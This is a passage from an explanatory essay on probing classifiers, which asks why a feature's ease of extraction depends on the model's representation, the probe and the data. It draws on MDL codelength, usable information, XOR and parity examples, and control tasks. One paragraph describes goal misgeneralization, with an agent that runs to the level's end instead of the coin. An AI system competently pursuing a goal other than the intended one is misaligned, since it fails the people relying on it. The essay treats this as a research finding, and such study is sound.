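# Why the ease of extracting a feature depends on the feature, the model's representation and the probe

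## What does it mean to say that a feature is easy to extract?

Each layer of a neural network that processes text computes a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and passes it to the next layer. Researchers call this vector the network's *representation* of the input at that layer. The individual numbers aren't labeled, so nobody can tell by looking at them whether they encode, say, the presence of a negation. Since about 2015, researchers have therefore trained a separate classifier, which they call a *probe*, to predict the property from the vector. The property is a *feature*, something that is either true or false of an input, such as "the sentence contains a negation".

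Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a survey of the method, describes probing with two functions. A model *f* maps an input *x* to an output, and *f<sub>l</sub>(x)* is its representation of *x* at layer *l*. A probe *g* maps *f<sub>l</sub>(x)* to the feature. The model is usually *frozen* while the probe trains, which means that the model's weights (the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour) do not change, so training the probe does not alter the representation.

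A feature is easy to extract, or highly extractable, when training a probe to predict it accurately takes little data and effort. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) uses the word "dog" as an example. From a sentence's vector, a probe may be able to predict with high accuracy both whether "dog" occurs in the sentence and whether it occurs as the subject of "run", but the first is easier to extract.

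Most of the language models in this research have gone through two rounds of training. In *pre-training*, a large network learns from a large amount of unlabelled text, for instance by predicting words that its developers have blanked out. In *fine-tuning*, training continues from the resulting weights on a smaller, labelled dataset for one task. Fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore the representations.

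### The lawyer and the judge

The standard example comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), meaning that if the first is true, the second must be too. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned Google's 2018 language model BERT on MNLI, a large crowdsourced collection of sentence pairs. The model did well on MNLI's own test set. The researchers then tested it on pairs, built from templates, in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise but the premise does not entail it. Guessing would give 50% accuracy on these pairs. When the hypothesis swapped the subject and object, as in "the lawyer followed the judge" and "the judge followed the lawyer", BERT predicted entailment and its accuracy was 0%. Its accuracy was 39% on pairs such as "the actor and the doctor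 saw the artist" and "the actor saw the doctor".

In this task, the *intended feature* (many papers call it the target feature) is whether the premise entails the hypothesis, which determines the correct answer. Whether all the hypothesis's words occur in the premise is a *spurious feature*, meaning that it is correlated with the correct answer in the training data but need not be elsewhere. The correlation is strong in MNLI, where McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs in which full word overlap came with entailment and 261 in which it did not. Those 261 pairs are evidence against relying on word overlap, but 133 of them have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis ("I don't care", "I care"). A model can get these 133 right with a separate rule about negation and still rely on word overlap for other pairs.

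Evidence suggests that BERT's representations contain information about who followed whom. Lovering and colleagues cite earlier work in which a probe recovered semantic roles, such as who performs an action and who undergoes it, from BERT with over 90% accuracy. McCoy and colleagues note that BERT does well on tests of subject-verb agreement, which require telling a subject from an object. This raises the question of why a model would rely on a feature that is right about nine times in ten when its representations also contain the information needed for a better one. Lovering and colleagues proposed that this depends on how extractable each feature is and how much evidence against the spurious feature the training data contain, and they report correlations consistent with this.

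*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automated the search for features such as word overlap in BERT and in RoBERTa, a close relative, after both were trained on MNLI. A language model proposed surface patterns, written as small programs, and the pipeline kept those that correlated with a label. It then edited each pattern out of real sentence pairs, aiming to leave the relation between the sentences intact, and measured whether the classifier's prediction changed. The search found word overlap and negation again, and the edits confirmed nine of ten candidate patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The editing step matters because a correlation in the data does not prove that a model uses it. For example, "never" is associated with the label "contradiction" in MNLI at an odds ratio of 2.86, but that does not show how a trained BERT uses the word, if at all.

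Later chat models vary a great deal on the overlap pairs. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested several of them with a plain instruction and no worked examples. On pairs where entailment was the wrong answer, GPT-4 scored 100%, while three sizes of LLaMA2-Chat scored between 40% and 42.2%. GPT-4 scored only 73.5% on a narrower type of overlap, in which the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise (for example, "the senators contacted the artists" from "the authors in front of the senators contacted the artists"). Every model was given the same sentences, so the features cannot explain the gap between GPT-4 and LLaMA2-Chat here.

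Ease matters because training data often fit two features equally well, and a model may then adopt whichever is easier to extract. It keeps using that feature in new situations where the two no longer coincide. An agent, a program that chooses actions to earn reward, may then competently pursue the wrong goal, which researchers call *goal misgeneralization*. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a video game in which the coin always stood at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the same example to explain the term.

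Langosco and colleagues remark that "move right" appears to be easier for the agent to learn than "move to the coin". That is plausible, but if the only evidence that a feature was easy is that the model ended up using it, then saying the model used it because it was easy is circular. For ease to explain the result of training, it has to be measured separately, ideally before that training.

### Counting bits

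A probe's accuracy, the share of new cases it gets right, can be a misleading measure of how easy a feature is to extract. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, trained probes on frozen representations from ELMo, an early pre-trained language model. In one task, the probe had to predict each word's part of speech. In a control task, it had to predict a tag that the experimenters had assigned to each word at random and kept the same wherever the word appeared, so the probe could succeed only by memorising. On ELMo's lowest layer, the probe scored 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on the random ones. Judged by accuracy alone, ELMo's representations would seem to encode arbitrary tags better than grammar. Accuracy also changes with the probe's size and training settings, which *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*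 (2025) gives as its reason for using another measure.

Voita and Titov instead use *codelength*, the number of bits needed to send a feature's labels to someone who already has the representations. Papers usually call it minimum description length, or MDL. A shorter code means the feature is easier to extract. On the layer just mentioned, the real part-of-speech tags took 173 kilobits and the random ones 302, so the real tags were easier by this measure, as one would expect, whereas accuracy had ranked the random ones as easier.

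A standard result of information theory is that if a probe gives the correct label a probability *p*, a code built on the probe's predictions can send that label in −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits. At *p* = ½ the label takes one bit, the same as sending a yes-or-no label without a probe. At *p* = 0.93 it takes about 0.1 bits, and at *p* = 0.01, when the probe is confident and wrong, it takes more than 6.6 bits. Adding up these code lengths gives the probe's usual training loss (cross-entropy), expressed in bits.

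The receiver needs the probe to decode the labels, but sending the probe's weights would take bits too. The *online code*, also called the prequential code, avoids sending them. Both the sender and the receiver have the representations, but only the sender has the labels. They agree beforehand on the probe's form, random starting point and training procedure. The transmission then works as follows:

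1. The sender transmits a first block of labels with no probe, at the full price of log<sub>2</sub> *K* bits each, where *K* is the number of possible labels.
2. Both parties train the same probe on that block. Since everything about the training is the same on both sides, they end up with identical probes.
3. The sender uses the probe's predictions to encode the next block, and the receiver uses the same predictions to decode it.
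4. Both now hold more labels. They train a new probe on all of them, use it for the following block, and continue until the labels run out.

For *n* labels, with blocks ending at positions *t*<sub>1</sub> < *t*<sub>2</sub> < … < *t<sub>S</sub>* = *n*, the total is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

Here *x* stands for the representations, *y* for the labels, and *p*<sub>θ<sub>i</sub></sub> for the predictions of the probe trained on the first *t<sub>i</sub>* examples. In every block after the first, the probe predicts labels it was not trained on, so memorising earlier labels saves bits only if what it memorised comes up again. A probe that predicts well early on encodes all the later blocks in few bits, whereas a probe that needs most of the data first has by then encoded most of the labels using poor predictions,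 which takes more bits. The total number of bits therefore reflects both how well the probe ends up predicting and how much data it took to get there. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, describe this total as the area under the curve that plots the probe's loss against the number of training examples.

The table uses invented figures for 1,000 sentence pairs and two yes-or-no features, word overlap and entailment. It gives the number of bits needed to send each feature's labels.

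| Labels sent | Probe has trained on | Word overlap, bits per label | Word overlap, bits in block | Entailment, bits per label | Entailment, bits in block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | nothing | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 labels | 0.6 | 60 | 0.95 | 95 |
| 201–400 | 200 labels | 0.3 | 60 | 0.8 | 160 |
| 401–1,000 | 400 labels | 0.1 | 60 | 0.5 | 300 |
| All 1,000 | | | 280 | | 655 |

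Without a probe, encoding either set of labels would take 1,000 bits. With a probe, the word-overlap labels take 280 bits and the entailment labels take 655. After 400 examples, the probe for word overlap gives the correct label a geometric mean probability of about 0.93, compared with about 0.71 for the entailment probe. Researchers sometimes report a ratio instead. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025), for example, divides the number of bits needed without a probe by the codelength. This "compression" is 3.6 for word overlap and 1.5 for entailment.

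To compare the two features, Lovering and colleagues divide the codelength of the spurious feature by that of the intended one. The result is the *relative extractability* of the intended feature:

$$\frac{L(\text{spurious})}{L(\text{intended})} = \frac{280}{655} \approx 0.43$$

A ratio above 1 means the intended feature is easier to extract. Here the ratio is below 1, so the spurious feature is easier, and sending the entailment labels takes about 2.3 times as many bits as sending the word-overlap labels. The ratio is not the probability that a model will use word overlap, and it does not mean that learning entailment takes 2.3 times as many examples. It also depends on choices unrelated to the features, such as the size of the first block. Both totals include the same 100 bits for that block, which pull the ratio towards 1. Without them, the ratio would be 180/555, or 0.32. Voita and Titov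 keep this effect small by making their first block 0.1% of the dataset.

The two features mostly occur together in the training data, so Lovering and colleagues measure each codelength on examples chosen to separate them. For the spurious feature, they train a classifier to distinguish inputs that have only that feature from inputs that have neither. For the intended feature in English sentences, they train one to distinguish inputs that have both features from inputs that have only the spurious one, so that the spurious feature doesn't help. Some of their codelengths are longer than the code needed to send the labels without a probe. They attribute this to overfitting, because classifiers trained on the small early blocks made confident mistakes on later ones, and such mistakes add many bits to the codelength.

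### What "easier" leaves out

A claim based on codelengths that feature A is easier to extract than feature B is incomplete unless it specifies which model computed the representations, at which stage of its training, what kind of probe read them, and how much data the probe had. Belinkov makes much the same point about probing in general, noting that the score depends on the probe and its dataset as well as on the original model and its training data. Codelength depends on all of these too.

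Two papers can both report a feature's codelength and mean different things by it. Voita and Titov train a small network on top of frozen representations. Lovering and colleagues train their classifier "without freezing any parameters", so the whole pre-trained network learns to detect the feature, and its representations change as it learns. A feature that is hard for a small probe to learn might be easy for a network that can change its own layers. The starting weights also matter. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) defines codelength as a function of the dataset, the model's initial parameters and the training algorithm, and the value also varies with the order of the examples. A codelength measured from a pre-trained model's weights therefore need not hold once fine-tuning has changed them.

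The amount of data is the easiest of the four to overlook, because it seems to affect only precision. In the invented example, stopping after 200 labels gives a ratio of 160/195, or 0.82, and stopping after 400 gives 220/355, or 0.62, with the model, probe and features unchanged. The order stays the same there, but Whitney and colleagues construct a case in which more data reverses it. The label is the parity (odd or even) of the sum of certain bits in the input, and the experimenter does not know which bits. One representation is a copy of the label with some errors mixed in, and the other is the raw input. With few examples, the faulty copy gives the shorter code because a probe can use it immediately. Once the examples well outnumber the input bits, a probe can work out from the raw input which bits count and predict the label without mistakes. Each further label then adds almost nothing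 to the code length for the raw input. The faulty copy still adds bits for every label, because a probe using it can never do better than the copy's error rate, so with enough data the raw input gives the shorter code.

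## Why can ease of extraction not belong to the feature alone?

Let *a* and *b* be independent fair coin flips, each recorded as 0 or 1, and let *c* be their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. For a pair of sentences, *a* might record whether the premise contains a negation, *b* whether the hypothesis does, and *c* whether exactly one of them does, as with "I don't care" and "I care". Suppose one model represents the pair as the vector (*a*, *b*) and another as (*a*, *c*).

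Neither model has lost any information, because *c* is 1 exactly when *a* and *b* differ, and *b* is 1 exactly when *a* and *c* differ. The *mutual information* between a representation and a feature is the average number of bits by which knowing the representation reduces uncertainty about the feature. Here it is 1 bit for *b* and 1 bit for *c* in both representations.

A logistic probe, the usual linear probe for yes-or-no features, computes a score *z* = *w*<sub>0</sub> + *w*<sub>1</sub>*a* + *w*<sub>2</sub>*b* from (*a*, *b*) and converts it into a probability that the feature holds. The probability is above ½ if *z* is positive and below ½ if *z* is negative. When trained to predict *b*, the probe can set *w*<sub>1</sub> to zero, make *w*<sub>2</sub> large and set *w*<sub>0</sub> to −*w*<sub>2</sub>/2. The larger *w*<sub>2</sub> is, the closer the probability of the correct label gets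 to 1.

No weights do the same for *c*. The inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) need positive scores, and (0, 0) and (1, 1) need negative ones. But each pair of scores adds up to 2*w*<sub>0</sub> + *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>, which cannot be both positive and negative. Some weights get three of the four cases right, but the confident mistake on the fourth adds more bits than the other three remove. The probe therefore does best by giving every case a probability of ½, which takes 1 bit per label, the same as having no probe. If the representation is (*a*, *c*) instead, the probe can extract *c*, and *b* takes 1 bit per label.

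| Representation | Feature | Mutual information | Bits a linear probe can get | Bits a small nonlinear probe can get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (*a*, *b*) | *b* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (*a*, *b*) | *c* | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (*a*, *c*) | *b* | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (*a*, *c*) | *c* | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Codelengths show the same reversal. Suppose there are 1,000 labels, the first 100 are sent uncompressed at one bit each, and 100 examples are enough for a linear probe to learn whatever it can learn. On (*a*, *b*), the labels for *b* take a little over 100 bits and those for *c* about 1,000. If *c* is the intended feature and *b* the spurious one, relative extractability is about 0.1. On (*a*, *c*), with the same features, examples and probe, it is about 10.

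A slightly larger probe removes the difference. Since *c* = *a* + *b* − 2*ab*, a probe that can multiply two entries can compute *c* exactly, and so can a network with two hidden units. Only four inputs exist, so such a probe needs little data beyond one example of each.

Although *c* combines *a* and *b*, *b* is equally a combination of *a* and *c*, so being a combination does not make *c* harder by nature. Which features count as basic and which as combinations depends on what the representation stores.

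*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) gives a careful version of this reply. It measures a feature by the lowest *degree* of probe that can extract it, where degree is the largest number of the representation's entries that the probe multiplies together. In one experiment, the researchers embedded two bits in 64 dimensions with a random affine map (a linear map plus a shift) and asked whether the bits matched. A linear probe scored 0.501, about chance, and a quadratic probe scored 1.000. They also tested five logical combinations of features at six layers of two Pythia language models. XOR needed degree 2 and a three-way parity needed degree 3 at both early and late layers, and the paper concludes that the degree is intrinsic to the task.

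The stability across layers is a real finding, and the mathematics holds for any affine change of representation. But turning (*a*, *b*) into (*a*, *c*) is not affine, and it lowers the degree of *c* from 2 to 1. The Pythia results show that these models store the ingredients linearly at every layer tested (a linear probe recovered each of them perfectly) but do not store the XOR that way, though other trained models may. *Compressed Computation* (2025) cites a 2024 observation by Marks that trained models commonly contain directions from which a linear probe can read the XOR of two input features. The paper's own toy network has such directions, but reading the XOR takes weights of up to about 13, compared with 4 for reading one of the bits. A probe whose training penalises large weights will therefore tend to favour the single bit, even though both are linearly readable.

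### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives a general definition that covers the table above. The definition starts from a *predictive family* 𝒱, the set of predictors that someone is allowed to use, such as all logistic probes. Each predictor *f* takes an input *x*, or no input (written ∅), and returns a probability for every possible label. If any member of the family can output a certain prediction, the family must also contain a member that outputs the same prediction whatever the input is. Logistic probes satisfy this condition because their weights can be zero, which makes them ignore the input.

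The definition then compares the best member that sees the input with the best member that does not:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log_2 f[x](y)\big],\qquad H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](y)\big]$$

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$$

Here *X* is the representation, *Y* is the feature, 𝔼 is an average over examples, and "inf" is the lowest value that members of the family can reach or approach. The last line is the *usable information*, which papers usually call 𝒱-information. For logistic probes on (*a*, *b*), the lowest average loss without the input is 1 bit per label for either feature. With the input, it is 0 bits for *b* and 1 bit for *c*, so the usable information is 1 bit about *b* and 0 bits about *c*.

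Usable information is never negative, and it is zero when the input and the feature are independent. If the family contains every possible function, it equals mutual information. If the family contains only linear predictors of a numerical quantity with normally distributed errors, it equals R² (the share of variance that a regression explains) up to a scaling factor. *When Does Text Inform?* (2026) uses this linear form to measure how much a text adds to a numerical forecast, and describes it as "representation-dependent by construction".

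Processing an input can increase usable information, although it cannot increase Shannon information. The *data processing inequality* states that, for any function *t*, *t*(*X*) cannot carry more Shannon information about *Y* than *X* does, because anyone who has *X* can compute *t*(*X*) and make every prediction it allows. This reasoning assumes a predictor that is free to compute *t*. The inequality would hold for usable information too if, for every *f* in the family, the family also contained the function that applies *t* and then *f*. The family of logistic probes does not contain the function that takes the XOR and then reads it off. Turning (*a*, *b*) into (*a*, *c*) therefore raises the linearly usable information about *c* from 0 to 1 bit. It also lowers the linearly usable information about *b* from 1 bit to 0, even though no Shannon information is lost.

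Xu and colleagues illustrate the gain with encrypted messages. Anyone with unlimited computing power can decrypt an RSA message if they know the public key, and can encrypt it again, so the encrypted and plain versions carry the same Shannon information about, say, the message's topic. But a program for classifying ordinary language can extract almost nothing about the topic from the encrypted version and a good deal from the plain one. On this view, a pre-trained network does something similar to decryption when it turns text into vectors that a simple classifier can use.

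Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality, whereas Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) write in *Data Checklist* that it is not one. They do not disagree about the mathematics. The inequality is a theorem about Shannon information, and the matching statement about usable information need not hold.

The predictive family can be large. Zhang and colleagues note that most neural networks fine-tuned with no frozen weights qualify as predictive families. They fine-tuned T5-base, a Google language model, on SNLI, an older collection of sentence pairs similar to MNLI. Given the full pairs, the model could use 0.969 bits of information about the label. When the researchers masked every word that the premise and hypothesis did not share, it could still use 0.289 bits. Almost 30% of the information T5-base can use is available from the overlapping words alone.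 Both numbers measure what T5-base can use from SNLI, and another family of models could give different numbers.

Unlike codelength, usable information does not reflect how many examples are needed to find the best predictor in the family. Any real measurement still uses limited data, and Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting error. The bound typically halves when the sample size quadruples, and it is larger for richer families.

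### What an unrestricted probe would find

The best-known argument against treating probe results as facts about a representation concerns a probe with no limits. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, assume that BERT never gives the same vector to two different words in context. The assumption is mild because there are countably many sentences and uncountably many vectors, so an exact collision would be extremely unlikely, though this reasoning ignores the limited precision of computer arithmetic. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) claims that language models in general have the property assumed for BERT.

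If no two sentences share a representation, some function BERT<sup>−1</sup> turns representations back into sentences. Writing *S* for the sentence and *T* for a linguistic property such as part of speech, Pimentel and colleagues apply the data processing inequality twice:

$$I(T;S)\;\ge\; I(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S))\;\ge\; I\big(T;\mathrm{BERT}^{-1}(\mathrm{BERT}(S))\big)=I(T;S)$$

The first and last terms are the same, so all of them are equal. BERT's representation of a sentence therefore contains exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. The proof assumes only that BERT gives different sentences different representations, so it applies equally to any network that does this, including a better model or a network with random weights that has never seen any text. A perfect probe would give them all the same score. Pimentel and colleagues say that we would learn about language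 from such a probe, not about the representations.

Therefore, when a feature is easier to extract from one representation than from another, and neither has lost information, the difference comes from some restriction on the probe. The restriction may be on the functions the probe can compute, as with the logistic probe above, on the number of examples, or on what the training procedure can find in a given time.

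The experiments in the same paper show that a researcher cannot avoid such restrictions by choosing a powerful probe. Pimentel and colleagues compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context, on part-of-speech tagging in eleven languages. For each estimate they trained 50 networks of varying size and kept the best. In theory, fastText cannot leave less uncertainty about the tag than BERT, because BERT's vector for a word determines which word it is, and the word determines the fastText vector. Yet in Turkish, with about 38,000 training words, the probe on BERT left 0.36 bits of uncertainty per tag and the probe on fastText left 0.23. BERT did clearly better in only five of the eleven languages. The researchers attribute the results that contradict the theory to the difficulty of learning the step from BERT's vector to the word from a finite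 training set. With that much data, the information was easier to extract from fastText's vectors, even though BERT's vectors also contained it.

Image models show the same effect when the probe is restricted to be linear. *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (2019) used encoders that were invertible by design, so they all preserved all the information in an image. A linear classifier was more accurate on the outputs of some encoders than on raw pixels, and significantly less accurate on the outputs of others.

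Pimentel and colleagues accept that BERT may make grammatical information easier to extract than it is from the words themselves, and they call for a rigorous definition of ease but do not attempt one. They also mention a reason to care about simple probes, which may reveal whether information is arranged in a way that later users of the representation can exploit. That reason ties ease to a particular user. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) separates three matters that a single probe score can conflate: whether the information is present, whether a linear probe can decode it, and how complex a decoder has to be. Shannon information settles only whether the information is present.

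### Could description length supply an intrinsic measure?

Perhaps a feature is easy to extract if a short program can compute it. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. For a feature, we can use the length of the shortest program that reads an input and outputs whether the feature is present. This definition doesn't involve a probe or a neural network. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* describes the complexity of an object as "an absolute and objective quantification of the amount of information in it".

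The length of a program also depends on the programming language, but the *invariance theorem* limits how much. For any two general-purpose languages, an object's complexities in the two languages differ by at most a constant that is the same for every object. This is because one can write an interpreter for either language in the other and put it in front of any program. The constant is the length of the longer interpreter.

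The constant can be enormous, though. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller imagines tossing a coin a million times and recording the results as a string *s*. On an ordinary computer, the shortest program for *s* almost certainly has about a million bits. He then defines a second computer that prints *s* when its program is the single bit 0. When a program begins with 1, this computer drops the 1 and runs the rest as the ordinary computer would. It can do everything the ordinary computer can with programs one bit longer, but the complexity of *s* on it is only one bit. The theory gives no reason to call either computer more natural than the other.

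Kolmogorov expected the problem to be small in practice. In a passage quoted in *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), he says that reasonable languages would agree to within hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, so the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* would be practically unique. But two features keep their order in every such language only if their complexities differ by more than twice the constant, and many features researchers study are much simpler than a novel. If `h` and `p` hold the words of the hypothesis and the premise, the Python expression `set(h)<=set(p)` tests for full word overlap in 14 characters, or 112 bits. Differences between features of this size are smaller than the disagreement Kolmogorov was prepared to accept.

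Nobody has a short program for detecting entailment, and it probably stays more complex than word overlap in any programming language Kolmogorov would have called reasonable. But this ranking applies to programs that start from raw text. A pre-trained model's representations work more like a programming language with a large library of built-in commands, which holds far more than a few hundred bits. If entailment were one of those commands, the program for it would be very short.

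Müller tried to remove the dependence on the language by averaging over all computers, giving less weight to those that are hard for other computers to imitate. He proved that no such average exists for the set of all computers. He also gives a reason to expect other attempts to fail. Describing a physical object by a string requires choosing an encoding, and any two lossless encodings differ by a reshuffling of strings that a computer can carry out. There is no mathematical reason to prefer one encoding over its reshuffled version. Going from (*a*, *b*) to (*a*, *c*) is a small reshuffling of this kind, which swaps the strings 10 and 11 and leaves 00 and 01 alone. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) likewise treats the choice of a reference computer as equivalent to the choice of an encoding, and lists it among the field's outstanding problems.

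Even with an agreed programming language, program length would be a poor guide to how easy a feature is to extract, because it doesn't account for running time or training data. A short program can break RSA by trying every possible factor of the public key, but no probe will learn to do this.

### Is parity hard for every learner?

Parity is the strongest candidate for an intrinsically hard feature. It is the label in Whitney and colleagues' example, and it records whether a hidden set of positions in a string of *n* bits holds an odd number of ones. XOR is the case with two positions. A short program can compute parity, but there are proofs that it is hard to learn.

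The main proofs concern *statistical query* learners, which *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (Reyzin, 2020) surveys. Such a learner asks for the average value of some function of the input and label, rather than looking at individual examples, and receives an answer that may be off by up to a tolerance τ. Many standard methods fit this description. Gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, adjusts the weights using an average over examples, and according to *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) it faces the same lower bound when those averages are not accurate enough.

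Parities defeat such learners because any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are completely uncorrelated. A query that would reveal one of them gives almost no information about the others. There are 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible parities, and a learner needs at least

$$\frac{2^{n}\tau^{2}-1}{2}$$

queries to do even slightly better than guessing. For 60 bits and a tolerance of 0.01, that is about 58 trillion.

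A learner that can look at individual examples does far better. Each labelled string gives one linear equation, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, about which positions belong to the hidden set. A few more than 60 strings are normally enough to find all the positions by Gaussian elimination, the method taught in school for solving simultaneous equations. So the difficulty depends on the learner even when the input stays the same. The problem becomes harder if random errors flip some labels, because elimination then fails. Reyzin reports a widespread belief that no efficient algorithm of any kind can learn parities from noisy labels.

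The bound above shows only that every learner fails on some parity, so it also leaves open whether any particular parity is hard. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, answer this question for networks with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent with random noise added at each step. Such a network can compute a parity exactly if it has one more hidden unit than the parity has positions. But for every fixed parity with enough positions, training leaves the network's output almost uncorrelated with the parity unless the number of steps, or some other quantity such as the network's width, grows exponentially with the number of positions. This is because the gradients are so small that the added noise determines how the weights change.

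Shoshani and Shamir point out that the hardness of a fixed function is "necessarily algorithm- and model-dependent". An algorithm can trivially learn the function by ignoring its data and returning that function. They also cite work showing that ordinary gradient descent can learn any parity if the network and its starting weights are designed for the purpose. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) finds that even two common architectures differ in which parities they learn.

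These theorems also assume that the learner receives the raw bits, and changing the representation can reverse which features are easy to learn and which are hard. Suppose we take a random string *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x<sub>n</sub>* and replace its last bit with the parity of the whole string. The new string contains the same information and is just as random. A linear probe can now read the parity of the original string from the last position, with or without noise in the labels. But the old last bit, *x<sub>n</sub>*, is now the parity of all *n* positions in the new string. If *n* is large enough, it is therefore provably hard for Shoshani and Shamir's networks to learn, by their theorem.

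Although every language model starts from text, text has no single raw form, so raw input cannot be the standard for how easy a feature is to extract. A model that receives letters can work out whether a word has an odd number of letters by computing parity, but a model that receives each word as a single code number has to memorise the answer for each word. Besides, a probe on a later layer does not receive the raw input.

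### When "an easy feature" is safe shorthand

We can safely call word overlap easier to extract than entailment if we fix and state the model, training stage, probe and data, as in "word overlap takes fewer bits than entailment for a linear probe on the last layer of BERT, before fine-tuning, with 1,000 examples". Only the feature changes between the two measurements, so it accounts for the difference, and "word overlap is easy" can be shorthand for the full claim in the rest of the discussion.

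The two-bit example shows that reversals are possible, but not how often they happen. Pre-trained language models learn from similar text, so they may well agree about most ordinary features. Paren lists several rival definitions of a simple feature, including one that a smaller model can learn and one that a linear probe can read before training. Paren finds no consensus among them but expects them to agree closely except on specially constructed functions. If that is right, a ranking from one model will often hold in another. Researchers would learn this by measuring several models, and would still need to check the ranking wherever nobody had measured it. Someone who measured only the model that stores (*a*, *b*), and knew that models adopt whichever feature is easier for a linear probe, would correctly expect that model to adopt *b* but would be wrong to expect the same of the model that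 stores (*a*, *c*).

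## How much does the answer depend on the probe?

When a model stores two coin flips as (*a*, *b*), a linear probe can extract no information about whether they differ, but a probe with two hidden units can extract all of it. Only the probe differs between the two measurements. Probes in published work differ in size far more than these two. ELMo's vectors have 1,024 entries, so a linear probe that sorts words into 45 parts of speech has about 46,000 weights, while a probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units has more than a million. Lovering and colleagues let every weight in the model change as it learned the feature, so their probe was the entire network.

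A larger probe usually predicts a feature at least as accurately as a smaller one, but its accuracy is harder to interpret. If a large probe tags words with the correct part of speech, the vectors may be arranged by part of speech, with nouns in one region and verbs in another. Or the vectors may only identify each word, and the probe may have learned from its training data that "dog" is usually a noun.

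### Testing how much a probe can memorise

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the *control task* that Voita and Titov later used. Hewitt and Liang gave each word a random tag, drawn from the 45 real parts of speech at about their real frequencies. A word keeps its tag in every sentence, so "dog" might always be tagged as a past-tense verb. The probe has to identify the word from its vector and learn that word's tag from the training data, so it can do no better than chance on words missing from that data.

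The *selectivity* of a probe is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The table gives Hewitt and Liang's results, in percent, for the first layer of ELMo that takes context into account.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
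| The same, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Accuracy on the real tags hardly changes, while accuracy on the random tags ranges from 64% to over 93%. The large network's extra tenth of a point over the linear probe may therefore come from memorising words. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen entries during training, was the most popular way to keep probes from overfitting, but it did not make this one more selective. Shrinking the hidden layer, penalising large weights and training on fewer sentences each did, though Hewitt and Liang found no method that worked over a broad range of settings.

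The number of weights is a poor guide to how much a probe can memorise. The network with 10 hidden units has about 10,700 weights, less than a quarter as many as the unrestricted linear probe, but it scores 80.6% on the random tags, compared with 71.2% for the linear probe.

Which layer looks better can also depend on whether they are compared by accuracy or by selectivity. A linear probe is slightly more accurate on ELMo's first contextual layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it is more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because that layer's vectors make it easier to identify the word.

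Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) applied a version of this test to π0.5, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, they trained probes to predict task progress, defined as the fraction of a task's duration still remaining. They trained probes with hidden layers of up to 1,024 units on the true values and on values shuffled among the examples. The gap in performance between the two sets of probes remained large even for the biggest probes, and they concluded that the layer they probed encodes progress.

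Shuffling is a weaker test than Hewitt and Liang's, however. Their random tags stay with their words, so memorising them helps a probe on new sentences that contain the same words. Memorising shuffled progress values cannot help a probe of any size on held-out demonstrations of the same tasks. A large gap between held-out scores on true and shuffled values therefore shows only that the true values are predictable, not what the probe uses to predict them. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a linear probe that fitted progress very well (R² of 0.95). When they replaced the object named in the instruction, say a pear with an apple, and kept the images the same, the probe's output barely changed, although the robot would now be making no progress on the task as worded. The probe had probably relied on the images alone.

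### Is a weaker probe a better one?

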